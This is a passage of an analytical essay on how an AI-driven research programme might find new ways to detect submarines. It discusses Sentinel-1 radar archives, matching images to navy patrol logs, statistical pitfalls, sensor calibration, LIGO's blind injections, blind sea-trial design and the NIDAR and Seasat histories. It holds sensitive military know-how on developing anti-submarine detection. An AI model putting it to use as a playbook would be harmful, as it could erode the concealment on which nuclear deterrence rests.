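The most useful public archive is probably that of Sentinel-1, a series of European radar satellites. Pleskachevsky, Tings and colleagues (2026), in *First Processing of the Complete Sentinel-1 SAR Archive*, processed ten years of it, about 15 petabytes in 4.2 million scenes. Most scenes show land, coastal seas or polar waters. Over the open ocean, the satellites switch to "wave mode" and take one 20-kilometre-square image every 100 kilometres. Agram, Calef and colleagues (2024), in *Deformation monitoring with Sentinel-1 Wave mode data*, counted more than nine million of these images. They knew of no other public source that regularly covers the open ocean at a resolution of about 5 metres.

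Other archives record different quantities:

| Archive | Coverage | Finest detail | Main gaps in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1, wave mode | Open ocean since 2014, in separate squares | 4 to 5 m | Most of the ocean on any given day |
| Sentinel-1, wide modes | Coasts, enclosed seas, polar waters | 5 × 20 m to 20 × 40 m | Most of the open ocean |
| Altimetry (height of the sea surface) | Narrow tracks since the early 1990s; strips 120 km wide from the SWOT satellite since 2023 | Several km on the tracks; 250 m from SWOT | SWOT needs 21 days to complete its pattern |
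| Optical images | Land and coasts in detail; the whole ocean daily but coarsely | 10 to 30 m; 250 m to 1 km | Clouds and darkness; the detailed cameras usually skip the open ocean |
| Hydrophones (underwater microphones) | Six stations of the nuclear test-ban network, plus research and naval arrays | Sound up to about 100 hertz at the test-ban stations | Navies keep their own recordings secret |
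| Magnetic surveys | The whole Earth from satellites; lines surveyed by ships and aircraft | Global maps with a grid of about 4 km | Few lines in remote oceans, and rarely a repeat |

Coverage also varies over time. A power failure ended Sentinel-1B's imaging in December 2021, according to NASA, and its replacement did not reach orbit until December 2024. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) scheduled another handover, from the ageing Sentinel-1A to Sentinel-1D, for June 2026.

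Processing this much data is no longer a serious obstacle. In 2020, Pleskachevsky and colleagues needed about three weeks to process a year of wave-mode data, but for the new study they needed only three days. Their results would be of little use for finding submarines, though, because they reduced each wave-mode image to averages such as wave height and filtered out ships, wakes and oil. This processing could easily remove a faint submarine signature too, so the AI would have to start from the original images.

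Each wave-mode image covers 400 square kilometres, so nine million images cover about ten times the area of the world's oceans. A submarine that spent the whole decade at sea would therefore be inside roughly ten of them. A navy with an average of ten submarines at sea would have about 100 images of the water above its own boats. The wide-mode images would cover boats near coasts or in the far north much more often, but in less detail.

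### Matching patrol logs to old recordings

The ground truth comes from the submarines' own logs. Crews of missile submarines record their course, speed and depth, and they track their position carefully, partly because a missile's accuracy depends on knowing where it was launched. A program can compare the time and area of every archived recording with these logs and label the recordings that had a submarine underneath. For each of these, it picks a similar recording of water where the navy had no submarine. A few of these comparison recordings could include a foreign submarine, but too few to affect the results much.

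The logged positions will not match the images exactly. If the boat is moving at 5 metres per second, a clock error of one minute puts its position off by 300 metres, and a submerged crew's estimate of its position drifts between fixes. Agram and colleagues also found wave-mode images shifted by up to about 35 metres along the satellite's path. A trail on the surface would be behind the boat and might have drifted with the current. The AI would have to search a region around the logged position, which makes it more likely to find patterns that are there by chance.

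The satellite images are public, but the logs are among a navy's most closely guarded secrets. An AI company could download the whole Sentinel-1 archive and still not know which images to compare, so mainly governments that operate submarines could use this shortcut.

Navies and their researchers also have old measurements of wakes. In 1975 and 1979, the University of Washington's uncrewed vehicle SPURV II measured temperature, water velocity and electrical conductivity in submarine wakes at a tracking range off St Croix. Some results never reached other scientists. New radar studies of wakes reminded Sheres and Munk of work that had remained unpublished for about 40 years, which they recalled in *On John Isaacs' 1952 Measurements of Surface-Ship and Submarine Wakes*. An AI that could read all the reports and notebooks together would have an advantage.

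### What Seasat's images revealed

The best evidence that ocean images can contain unexpected effects comes from Seasat, which eoPortal's *SeaSat Mission* describes as the first satellite mission dedicated to oceanography. It carried the first civilian imaging radar in space. A power failure ended the mission in October 1978, after about 110 days. By then, the radar had imaged an area equal to about 20% of the Earth's surface, according to *SEASAT Report* (Case, Dashen and colleagues, 1985).

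Some Seasat images showed sandbanks tens of metres under water. *A Theory of the Imaging Mechanism of Underwater Bottom Topography* (Alpers and Hennings, 1984) called this "one of the great surprises" of the mission, because the satellite's radar waves penetrate only about a centimetre into seawater. A tidal current flows faster over a shallow bank than over the deeper water around it. Where the surface water speeds up, it stretches the small waves and makes the sea smoother. Where it slows down again, it squeezes them together and makes the sea rougher. The radar detects this difference in roughness.

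Alpers and Hennings tested their theory almost entirely with existing information. They took the depths from sea charts and the currents from a tidal atlas. But the theory also needed the time small waves take to recover from a disturbance, which nobody had measured in the open ocean. Theoretical estimates ranged from about 5 to 47 seconds, and their theory matched the radar images only if the time was 30 to 40 seconds.

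Alpers, Campbell and colleagues (2004) report in *Underwater Topography* that the theory predicted at least four times less contrast at the shorter radar wavelength of the later European ERS satellites, but that sandbanks stood out much more clearly than that in the ERS images. Models improved, but researchers still had to calibrate radar depth charts with sonar. The effect disappears when the tide turns, and it needs enough wind to make small waves but not so much that the waves hide the pattern. In 1969, Dutch researchers had already noticed it in aircraft radar images, nine years before Seasat made it widely known.

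Seasat's images also showed unexpected ship wakes. Instead of spanning Kelvin's full angle of about 39°, many were bright, narrow Vs, some only about 3° wide and more than 10 kilometres long. Case and colleagues, members of a group of scientists called JASON that advises the US government, first considered internal waves as the cause. To detect a fractional change ε in the radar echo, an analyst needs about 1/ε² independent pixels just to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. For a ship's internal waves, ε was only about 0.0001, which requires 100 million pixels, and a wake had at most 10,000. So the Vs had to come from surface waves, but the group could not work out which ones. Nobody had matched the images to particular ships, so the ships' sizes and speeds were unknown. The group concluded that it might take an experiment to find the answer.

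Experiments followed in 1983 and 1984, using ships with known speeds. *SEASAT III and IV* (Case, Callan and colleagues, 1984) reports that narrow Vs appeared in Dabob Bay, near Seattle, and in the Gulf of Alaska, where a ship should not have made visible internal waves. Observers in Dabob Bay could see short surface waves coming directly from the ship. Seasat's radar responded mainly to waves about 30 centimetres long, whose energy travels at roughly 0.34 metres per second. If a ship moves at 7 metres per second, these waves spread sideways by 0.34/7 of the distance it travels, forming an angle of about 2.8° on each side. The radar in Dabob Bay measured 2.6°.

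The angle was easy to explain once somebody had the right idea, but the brightness was not. The JASON group still had no useful way to calculate the strength of these waves and put the theoretical uncertainty at a factor of ten or more. Later work included a 1987 experiment in a Scottish loch, described in *Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging of Ship-Generated Internal Waves*. *Radar Backscatter of a V-like Ship Wake from a Sea Surface* (Zilman and Miloh, 1997) cited an accepted mechanism, the scattering of radar by short waves that spread out from the ship. But 24 years after Seasat, *Ship Wakes and Their Radar Images* (Reed and Milgram, 2002) still described a controversy over whether those short waves came from the steady flow around the hull or from irregular disturbances such as breaking waves.

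Seasat shows that a large set of images can reveal effects the experts did not expect, even when people collected the images for other purposes. It is weaker evidence that old archives hide such effects, because Seasat was a new instrument and people noticed its surprises fairly quickly. The surprises also concerned surface ships and shallow seabeds. Science Applications International Corp.'s *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research* explains that these surprises made researchers doubt whether existing models could predict a submarine's radar signature, which started a long argument about hunting submarines with radar. The doubt was reasonable, but it didn't show that submarines were visible to radar.

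A superhuman scientist would probably have needed much less than 24 years. The JASON group rejected internal waves by calculation before experiments confirmed that they were right to do so, and estimating the angle takes only a few lines of calculation. But Seasat's radar always pointed down at nearly the same angle, about 23° from the vertical. In the Gulf of Alaska, a clearly visible wake vanished when researchers changed their radar's angle from about 30° to about 50°, an effect the Seasat images could not have shown.

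The sandbanks are the more encouraging precedent for a navy. Researchers could test a theory about sandbanks from their desks because charts already provided the ground truth. Nobody had compiled equivalent records for the ships, so the researchers went to sea. For submarines, a navy's patrol logs would provide the ground truth.

### How many matched recordings a search needs

Suppose the AI has a million candidate patterns, each a rule that scores a recording on something like the brightness of a strip of a certain width. The AI applies every rule to pairs of recordings, one with a submarine and one without, and guesses that the submarine is in the recording with the higher score. With a worthless rule, the guess is correct half the time.

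If the true pattern appears whenever a submarine is present, and never otherwise, a rule based on it will be right every time. A worthless rule has about a 1 in 34 million (1 in 2²⁵) chance of getting 25 pairs right. With a million worthless rules, the chance that at least one gets all 25 right is about 3%, compared with 6% for 24 pairs. So 25 pairs are enough to keep the risk of a false discovery in the whole search below 5%.

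A fainter pattern, such as a rule that is right only 60% of the time, needs far more pairs. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of the million rules can have only a 1 in 20 million chance of passing by luck. With 700 pairs, a worthless rule gets 350 right on average, with a typical spread of 13, so the pass mark has to be about 420. The genuine rule averages 420 right, which gives it an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,100 pairs.

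| How often the rule picks correctly | Pairs needed with a million candidates | Pairs needed with a billion candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 25 | 35 |
| 75% | about 110 | about 160 |
| 60% | about 700 | about 1,050 |
| 55% | about 2,800 | about 4,200 |
| 51% | about 71,000 | about 105,000 |

(Except in the first row, the figures give an even chance of success.)

Testing a thousand times as many ideas raises the number of pairs needed by only about half, which suits an AI that can produce ideas easily. These figures hold only if the AI writes down its candidates before looking at the data or counts every variation it tries. An AI that keeps adjusting a rule until it fits may have tested billions of variations without counting them.

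The strength of the pattern matters much more. With about 100 wave-mode images from its own patrols, the navy in the earlier example could hope to find a pattern that picks correctly about three-quarters of the time. It would have almost no chance of finding one that picks correctly only 60% of the time. The archive has millions of extra comparison images, which help with strong patterns. If a rule always ranked the submarine's image first among 100, four such results would be enough. Extra comparison images help much less with faint patterns, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the small number of images with a submarine.

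A pattern that is right 60% of the time would raise far too many false alarms to serve as a detector. It would still be an important discovery, because the navy would learn that an effect exists and the AI would have something to explain.

### When the pattern is really the weather

Submarines do not go to random places at random times, so something else may vary along with a submarine's presence and produce the pattern. This is called *confounding*. Suppose 60% of the images with a submarine come from winter, compared with 40% of the images without one, and winter seas are always rougher. A rule that picks the rougher image in each pair would be right 60% of the time. This would look exactly like the faint signature in the table, and collecting more pairs would make the AI more confident that the submarine caused it.

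Shipping traffic can mislead a rule in a similar way. A submarine leaving port crosses busy water, often with escorts, so a rule might respond to the long dark trails that surface ships leave. On patrol the captain avoids traffic, so a rule might respond to the absence of ships instead. Changes to the satellite can also be confounders. Agram and colleagues note that engineers adjusted one of the two wave-mode beams in June 2021, which improved its noise level by about 5 decibels. If a navy changed its patrol areas that summer, a rule that responded to the adjustment would seem to detect submarines.

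The remedy is to compare pairs of recordings from the same region, season and satellite beam, with similar wind, waves and ship traffic. Pleskachevsky and colleagues' sea-state database would help match wave conditions, since its typical error in wave height is about 0.4 metres. But researchers can't match recordings for a cause they haven't thought of or have no data on, such as the layers in the water, which a captain may seek out because they hide the submarine's sound.

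One good check is to shift the dates in the logs by a few days. The resulting false positions are in the same waters at nearly the same time of year, but the submarine was elsewhere. If the rule still detects a submarine there, it is responding to the place rather than the submarine. Planned routes from cancelled patrols would serve the same purpose.

The AI also needs *held-out data*, recordings it does not use until it has settled on a pattern. The navy should hold out entire patrols, years and stretches of ocean rather than random images, because two images from the same patrol share the same weather. The navy can do this unusually well because it can withhold the logs for the held-out patrols, even if the AI has already seen all the public images.

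A final test of a single rule needs fewer pairs because there is only one chance to pass by luck, rather than a million. For a rule that is right 60% of the time, about 70 pairs give an even chance of passing at the 5% level, and about 270 give a 95% chance. If the rule fails and the AI revises it, the held-out recordings have become part of the search and can't be used for another final test.

The most convincing held-out recordings are ones made after the navy fixes the detection rule. It could collect them by waiting for satellites to pass over its submarines on ordinary patrols. Two Sentinel-1 satellites normally take about 120,000 wave-mode images a month. With ten submarines at sea, about 16 images a year would have a submarine underneath, so collecting 70 would take more than four years. Using other satellites as well could shorten the wait.

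### What no archive contains

Averaging many measurements can sometimes recover a signal weaker than an instrument's noise. The 4-millimetre rise in the surface above the example submarine averages perhaps 2.5 millimetres across one of SWOT's 250-metre cells. If the random error in a cell is 5 centimetres, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05. Reaching a ratio of 5 would take 10,000 passes over submarines whose positions the navy knew to within a cell. SWOT sees most places about twice in 21 days, so ten boats at sea would provide around 350 passes a year, and 10,000 would take nearly 30 years. The result would only confirm that the rise exists, because a single pass over an unknown submarine would still have a ratio of 0.05.

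Other signals are too small to detect. Magnetic survey satellites orbit at around 450 kilometres. A hull that changes the field by 1 nanotesla at 500 metres changes it about 700 million times less at that height, while the instruments resolve roughly a tenth of a nanotesla. Radar satellites have a different problem, because smooth water reflects very little of the signal back to them. ESA gives Sentinel-1's noise level as −22 decibels, and where the echo is weaker than that, the image mostly shows the instrument's own noise. Seasat's narrow Vs appeared in calm seas, where the echo is weakest.

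Some information was never recorded. The test-ban hydrophones take 250 readings a second, so they cannot capture sound above 125 hertz, and no later analysis can restore it. The infrared camera at Tianjin recorded thermal wakes by measuring small patches of water, but a weather satellite's infrared pixel may be 750 metres wide. If a trail 50 metres wide and 0.02 °C warmer than its surroundings crossed that pixel, it would change the average by about 0.001 °C, which is less than the satellite can measure. No public archive contains years of fine infrared images from the middle of the ocean, so an AI would need somebody to fly an infrared camera there to test this effect on missile submarines.

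## Building and calibrating the instrument

Suitable infrared cameras already exist, so testing for a thermal wake mainly requires flights. Testing is harder when no existing sensor can measure the predicted effect, because somebody must first build an instrument and show that it works.

Engineers start with a laboratory prototype to test whether the principle works with real materials. They measure its noise, package it for a ship, aircraft or satellite, and calibrate it again in the field. At each stage they usually find faults they did not foresee in the design.

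### From a working principle to a noise figure

A small magnetometer from South Korea shows how much a calculated sensitivity can differ from a measured one. The device, described in *Portable Single-Beam Atomic Total-Field Magnetometer for Stand-off Magnetic Sensing* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shines a laser through a cell of rubidium vapour. Rubidium atoms behave like tiny magnets that wobble in a magnetic field, about 7,000 times a second for every microtesla, so the frequency of the wobble gives the strength of the field.

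Engineers state the noise of such a sensor per square root of a hertz, because averaging reduces it. A sensor with a noise of 1 nT/√Hz has a typical error of roughly 1 nanotesla after one second of averaging and 0.1 nanotesla after 100 seconds, if its errors are independent.

The team measured the magnetometer's noise in an open laboratory and also in a shielded chamber, which reduced disturbances from outside. Because some disturbances remained even there, they also estimated the sensor's own noise from the strength of its response and the scatter in very short readings. The last column below shows what the difference would mean for a hull that changes the field by 1 nanotesla at 500 metres, if the change falls with the cube of distance:

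| Source of the figure | Noise (pT/√Hz) | Distance at which the hull's signal equals one second's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the sensor's response | 21 | 1.8 km |
| Measurement in a shielded chamber | 580 | 600 m |
| Measurement in an open laboratory | 1,600 | 430 m |

Lee and colleagues call the 21 picotesla figure a lower bound. They attribute the higher noise in the chamber partly to vibration, an unsteady supply current and magnetised ferrite. A designer could list these sources in advance, but would have to build the sensor to learn how much noise each one adds.

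Averaging does not remove *drift*, a slow change in an instrument's readings while the quantity it measures stays constant. In *Earth's field diamond vector magnetometry with isotropic magnetic flux concentrators* (2025), a diamond magnetometer drifted by up to about 40 nanotesla an hour because of temperature changes. A submarine passing a similar sensor on the seabed at 5 metres per second would take 200 seconds to cover a kilometre. In that time the sensor could drift by 2.2 nanotesla, more than twice the hull signal given in the table.

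The best recent record of drift comes from *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of the same gravity sensor in a laboratory and at sea. The sensor would be a poor submarine detector, because a submerged boat weighs as much as the water it displaces and so hardly changes the gravity around it. The sensor lets a cloud of cold rubidium atoms fall and uses three laser pulses to split, redirect and recombine them. The resulting interference pattern shows how strongly gravity accelerated the atoms.

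The instrument also contains an ordinary accelerometer, which is less noisy over a second or two but drifts. The atoms provide a stable reference for correcting that drift. The team ran the instrument in the laboratory for 56 hours. When they averaged readings over about 22 hours, the combined system varied by about 0.02 milligal, or about 20 billionths of the Earth's gravity. The accelerometer alone varied about 70 times as much.

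### Taking the sensor to sea

In March 2026, Everitt and colleagues chartered a 29-metre ship for a week off northern Australia and installed the gravimeter in an ordinary passenger cabin. Its noise rose from 2.2 mGal/√Hz in the laboratory to about 7.5 at sea. The team calculated the two figures differently, so the threefold increase is only approximate. With three times the noise, the instrument needs about nine times as much averaging to reach the same precision, and the ship travels farther during each measurement.

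With the sensor fixed rigidly to the ship, two runs along the same 280-kilometre route differed by only 0.16 milligal on average. Without the correction from the atoms, the readings were off by about 570 milligal.

On other runs, the sensor hung in a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it level. After a tropical storm system passed, the ship repeatedly tilted further than the gimbal could turn, and one of the recordings became much noisier. For the rigid runs, the team corrected for the tilting in software, but the sea was calmer by then, so these runs don't show how well the software would have worked in the rougher conditions.

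A magnetometer on an aircraft picks up magnetic fields from the aircraft's engines, electronics and metal. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) describes flights with magnetometers rated at less than 0.08 pT/√Hz, thousands of times quieter than the Korean one in its chamber. On one flight, the magnetic noise was about 13 times higher inside the aircraft than on a boom outside it. Software estimated the aircraft's own field during the flight, and navigation worked about as well with the inside sensor as with the outside one.

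That suggests AI might make up for bad conditions, but the software could compare its readings with a map of the magnetic field below. No map shows the submarines, so software that keeps adjusting until the readings match the map might also remove a submarine's signal.

The Earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla, so an error of a hundredth of a degree in the aircraft's orientation can change the field measured along one axis by almost 9 nanotesla. Hager, Bryne and Jukić (2026) simulated this in *Scalar and Vector Airborne Platform Calibration Using Quantum and Classical Magnetometers* and found that orientation error would still limit accuracy even with better quantum sensors that measure the field's direction. Sensors that measure only the field's total strength are much less affected.

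A Chinese team kept its sensor away from the drone that carried it by hanging it 20 metres below. According to The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea* (2025), the team surveyed a 400-by-300-metre area off Weihai, and the drone's tracks crossed at 34 points. Two passes over the same point should give the same reading once the team has corrected for natural changes in the magnetic field, so the crossings are useful for calibrating the sensor during a survey. The survey's accuracy was about 2.5 nanotesla before corrections and 0.85 afterward. Even 0.85 nanotesla is close to the whole signal that the table gives for the hull at 500 metres.

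### The experimenters' regress

Suppose the new sensor passes these tests but registers nothing when a submarine sails by. The effect may not exist, or the sensor may be unable to register it. To know that a detector works, the experimenters must know that a signal is there, and to know that, they need a working detector. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He argues that calibration with a substitute signal can't provide an independent way out, and that scientists eventually settle the matter by negotiation, in which careers and other interests play a part.

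Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that moving masses produce. The American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Collins argues that physicists could not tell from the evidence alone who was right, because nobody knew what a working detector should register.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts that Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the data, but Weber's method of analysis could not find such pulses. A programming error also created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's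 claim and that calibration helped break the circle.

Collins answers that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by denying that an electrical pulse imitates a gravitational wave, according to a summary from Cardiff University. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that gravitational waves were an unusual case. He says the substitute signal is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish its adequacy when it is in doubt.

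Franklin seems right about Weber, whose method missed pulses that other people could find. But Collins's objection is stronger when less is known about the real signal. It has little force against a sensor for a hull's magnetic field, because a coil can produce the same kind of field, but much more against a sensor for an effect that an AI has predicted and nobody has measured.

### How LIGO practised on false signals

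Scientists at LIGO, the American observatory that made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015, had taken this problem seriously. LIGO has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, each with two perpendicular arms 4 kilometres long. A passing wave changes the difference between the arms' lengths by much less than the width of a proton.

Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, explain how the staff imitate a wave. They shine an extra laser on the mirror at the end of one arm and vary its power, so that the pressure of the light moves the mirror. Another sensor measures the reflected light, from which they calculate the force on the mirror to within a few percent. Then they check whether the usual analysis recovers the signal. Moving the mirror tests both the instrument and the analysis, whereas adding a false signal to the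 recorded data would test only the analysis. A real wave would act on the mirror slightly differently, but physicists understand the difference well, and it matters only at high frequencies.

Before 2015, a few members of the collaboration also had permission to inject signals in secret. On 16 September 2010, the detectors registered what looked like two dense stars or black holes merging. Hundreds of scientists knew it might be a test but treated it as real. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal had been injected.

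The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes a test in which a team secretly injected a fake signal. The team meant to imitate a black hole merging with a neutron star, but its software contained an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign at one detector. The search still found the signal, but the errors led the analysts to conclude that two black holes had merged, and to place them in the wrong part of the sky, toward Canis Major. For someone hunting submarines, a wrong location could be as bad as a missed detection.

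A real signal arrived on 14 September 2015. LIGO ran no secret tests during that observing run, but one of its technical notes still examined whether somebody could have injected the signal without permission. The staff also injected similar signals to check that the analysis recovered them correctly.

LIGO had two advantages that a submarine programme might lack. General relativity predicted the shape of the signal in detail before anyone had measured it. The collaboration also had two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, so it could ignore most local disturbances because they affected only one detector.

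### Imitating a submarine

Magnetic signatures are probably the easiest to imitate. A coil with an area of 10 square metres, 100 turns of wire and a current of 1 ampere produces a field of about 1 nanotesla at 50 metres, as much as the hull in the table produces at 500 metres. A boat could carry the coil past the sensor while a small team switched the coil on at secret times, as LIGO did with its injections. The team could then count how many signals the operators caught and how many alarms they raised while the coil was off. Those alarms would also help show whether the sensor was responding to the boat rather than the coil.

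The substitute still has to have the right shape. Lee and colleagues tested their magnetometer by measuring the signal from a lift up to 10 metres away. The signal from the lift's doors weakened roughly with the cube of distance, but the signal from the larger car and counterweight did not follow such a simple rule. A small coil would likewise imitate a 170-metre hull poorly at close range.

Old shipwrecks can serve as real steel targets for calibrating the instrument. Australian Defence Magazine's *Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (2026) reports that QuantX Labs detected a sunken ship from a drone. A wreck stays in the same place, so a team can return to it in different weather, but it has no wake, unlike a moving submarine.

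Wakes are harder to imitate because the engineers have to know which part of the disturbance to reproduce. A team that believed the old cooling-water explanation of thermal wakes might have calibrated its camera by towing a hose that released warm water. Even if the camera detected the warm water in every test, the team would not have known whether it could detect the wakes that Zhang and colleagues recorded.

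An uncrewed vehicle avoids this problem because it makes a real wake, whether or not anyone understands it. But a 6-metre vehicle would need a different speed to imitate each part of the wake of the example submarine travelling at 5 metres per second. It would have to travel at about 0.9 metres per second to produce the right pattern of surface waves, 0.18 metres per second to match the internal waves in the same layered water, and about 140 metres per second to match the Reynolds number, and so the turbulence. No single speed matches all three, so a team would have to know which one causes the signature before it could scale the result up.

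Franklin's solution is therefore incomplete. A coil can show that a magnetometer registers 1 nanotesla in a rough sea, but not that a submarine produces a newly predicted effect or that the effect is as strong as the AI calculated.

### What a superhuman designer could shorten

Human engineers can already work fairly quickly. Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) says the company and its partner AOSense took 15 months to get from three separate quantum motion sensors in a laboratory to a complete unit working in flight. They started with working sensors, whereas a sensor for a new effect would also have to be invented.

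A superhuman designer would save the most time by needing fewer prototypes. Suppose each version takes one month to design and three months to build and test, so five versions take 20 months. If the AI made design instantaneous, five versions would still take 15 months. If it also got the instrument right on the second attempt, the work would take six months. It could also save time by choosing commercially available parts. Lee and colleagues did this with their laser and data recorder, though they made the vapour cell themselves.

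The AI could also find faults quickly by comparing every log and measurement. After the envelope was opened, LIGO's staff needed only hours to trace the wrong results to the two software errors. But they never found out what caused a series of apparently random interruptions in the injection system in Washington State. A superhuman engineer might have guessed the cause at once, but confirming the repair would still take time. If a fault appears twice a month on average, the repaired system has to run without it for about six weeks. An unrepaired system would have a 5% chance of running that long without the fault.

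Measuring drift takes time for the same reason. Finding out whether a sensor's average reading changes from one 60-day period to the next takes at least 120 days. Running 120 sensors for one day would show how they differ but not how they age. Engineers can use heat to speed up some kinds of ageing, if they know which process causes the drift. *Compact Actively-Shielded Magnetic Field Coil within Mu-Metal Shields* (2026) reports that the zero points of one type of magnetometer typically moved by about 10 nanotesla over a month. Everitt and colleagues have 56 hours of stationary data and a six-hour navigation test, and they say their first priority is a trial lasting several weeks.

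Such trials also depend on ships. The University of Strathclyde tested a quantum navigation system aboard the *Galatea* while the crew kept maintaining buoys, and planned a second trial for the end of 2026, after upgrades. A government in a hurry could dedicate more ships, but it would still have to wait for rough weather. To test the predicted effect itself, it would have to send a submarine past the sensor.

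## Sea trials with one's own submarines

A navy can test a new sensor by ordering one of its own submarines to sail past. A reading is encouraging but proves little, because the sea produces odd readings all the time and the people watching the screen hope to see a submarine. The trial must also be designed so that it can show if the sensor doesn't work.

### How to set up a fair test

Suppose an aircraft carries the sensor over a square of ocean 20 kilometres across. Before each run, an officer outside the sensor team draws lots. On about half the runs the submarine crosses the square, and on the rest it waits 50 kilometres away. The aircraft flies the same route every time, and any escort ships follow the same routine so that they don't give away the answer. The operators write down whether they think a submarine is there and where it is, and hand in their log before anyone tells them the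 answer.

Runs with no submarine present matter as much as the others. An operator who reports a submarine on every run will never miss one, and only the empty runs can show that the reports are unreliable.

The trial also needs a record of the submarine's track that doesn't depend on the sensor. A submerged crew's estimate of its position drifts, so a navy can use a test range where microphones on the seabed follow a pinger attached to the hull. A submarine on patrol carries no pinger, so if there is any chance that the sensor responds to the pinger, a small uncrewed vehicle should carry an identical one across the square on the runs without the submarine.

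The crew then varies the boat's depth and speed, and the team repeats the trial in different seasons and sea states. This shows the conditions in which the detector works and tests the explanation for the signal. If the signal comes from the hull pushing water aside and shifting the surface, doubling the speed should make it four times as large, and it should weaken with depth at a rate theorists can calculate in advance. A signal that changes with neither speed nor depth probably has another cause. The team also has to avoid confounding these variables, for example by making fast runs on both rough and calm days.

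Runs on the same day provide less information than they seem to, because they share the same sea conditions. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, 20 runs in one storm provide about as much information as 3 runs in separate storms, and a thousand runs in that storm provide only about as much as 3.3.

The U.S. Navy says in its budget papers that experiments at sea are essential for proving or disproving new ideas in anti-submarine warfare. It also mentions successful blind tests of a way to find mines.

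### NIDAR and the echoes above the sea

American radar operators had talked since the Second World War about "spooks", unexplained echoes near submerged submarines. From 1956 to 1959, a destroyer unit in the Atlantic Fleet investigated them, mostly with the radars that aimed its ships' guns. The project was called NIDAR, for Nuclear Induction Detection and Ranging, after a theory that even the inventor of the name had abandoned by November 1958. *A Review of NIDAR* (Skolnik, 1975) summarised the results for the Naval Research Laboratory.

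The destroyer crews reported detecting submarines at ranges of up to 29 kilometres, in calm and rough seas and in places as different as Narragansett Bay and the Strait of Gibraltar. The submarines were as deep as 210 metres, and some crews said they had followed one for two hours.

On 15 January 1959, the destroyer USS *Glennon* and the submarine USS *Crevalle* sailed on the same course, nearly 9 kilometres apart. The submarine was moving at 2 knots with its keel 46 metres down. For an hour and a half, the destroyer's radar usually showed some sort of echo in roughly the right direction and distance. The echo persisted while the destroyer manoeuvred around another ship and when the submarine changed course without telling the destroyer. At times several echoes appeared, and the operator could not explain why. Finally the submarine raised its periscope to mark its position, and the radar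 detected that too.

Oddly, NIDAR operators got the strongest echoes from submarines about 4 to 5 kilometres away by pointing the antenna 6 to 8 degrees upward, hundreds of metres above the sea. To check that the echo did not come from the destroyer itself, they switched the power off and on and moved the antenna, which should have made a genuine echo disappear.

Crews also could not reproduce the effect on demand for a demonstration. Observers from the Naval Research Laboratory concluded from tests at sea that the operators were locking on to *sea clutter*, echoes from the sea itself. When the laboratory took over the project in 1959, it turned to surface wakes and periscopes instead.

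Skolnik argued that critics had wrongly rejected the observations together with the bad theories. By 1975, researchers had learned that radar can detect *convective cells*, bubbles of rising air. Echoes from these cells resemble the NIDAR echoes in their size, height, drift and irregular appearance. Warm ground often creates the cells over land, and moist air could create them over the sea because it is lighter than dry air.

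He suggested that the submarine triggered the cells. In his account, the hull shifts the surface above it, and this moving disturbance stirs the layer of moist air within 10 or 20 metres of the sea. Parcels of moist air then rise and merge into bubbles large enough for a radar to detect. Skolnik gave no calculation of the effect's strength and said the idea might be completely wrong.

It does look wrong for the January trial. The simplified hull model that gives a surface shift of 4 millimetres for a missile submarine gives only about 0.3 millimetres for the *Crevalle*, which was about 95 metres long and moving at 1 metre per second. Skolnik gives the sea state as 2, which means waves of up to half a metre, more than a thousand times as tall as the submarine's disturbance. Those waves were already stirring the same air. The crews also reported that depth made little difference, but the surface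 shift should have been nearly 40 times smaller at 210 metres than at 46.

These calculations count against Skolnik's mechanism, but not necessarily against the observations. His comparison with convective cells suggests a simpler explanation. Such cells also form naturally, so the operators may have been tracking cells unrelated to the submarine. They knew roughly where to look and had several echoes to choose from, so they could easily have picked the one that fitted. The submarine's unannounced turn is the best evidence against this explanation, but the destroyer also had sonar contact, and anyone who knew the sonar bearing would have known where the submarine had gone.

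Skolnik's review describes no runs without a submarine, so readers can't tell how often a similar echo appeared over empty water. The team could easily have found out by sending the *Crevalle* to a random bearing, keeping the sonar results from the radar operators, and asking them which of 12 equal sectors around the destroyer contained the submarine. Someone guessing would be right one time in 12 on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of being right four or more times in ten runs on different days.

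Even an unreliable effect could have passed this test. If the echo had appeared on only half the days, the operators would still have had nearly a 90% chance of getting at least four right. A failure would have made the crews' claims hard to believe. After a success, the team could have varied the boat's speed and depth and measured the moisture in the air to find the cause.

Nobody needed a theory of the echoes to do any of this. Trials with known submarines can therefore avoid much of the experimenters' regress, because the team can learn whether a reading depends on the submarine before anyone knows why. An AI that proposed a new effect could be wrong about the mechanism and still have found something useful.

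### A failed search and an early success

NASA failed at a much easier task in a test in the 1980s. *The War Beneath the Seas* (Beck, Willenson and Horrock, *Newsweek*, 1985) reports that the Navy told NASA roughly where two American submarines were, but NASA could not find them. The article describes the conditions as ideal because the boats were moving slowly just beneath the surface. It mentions the test in a discussion of satellite radar, which in theory should detect the ripples in a submerged submarine's wake.

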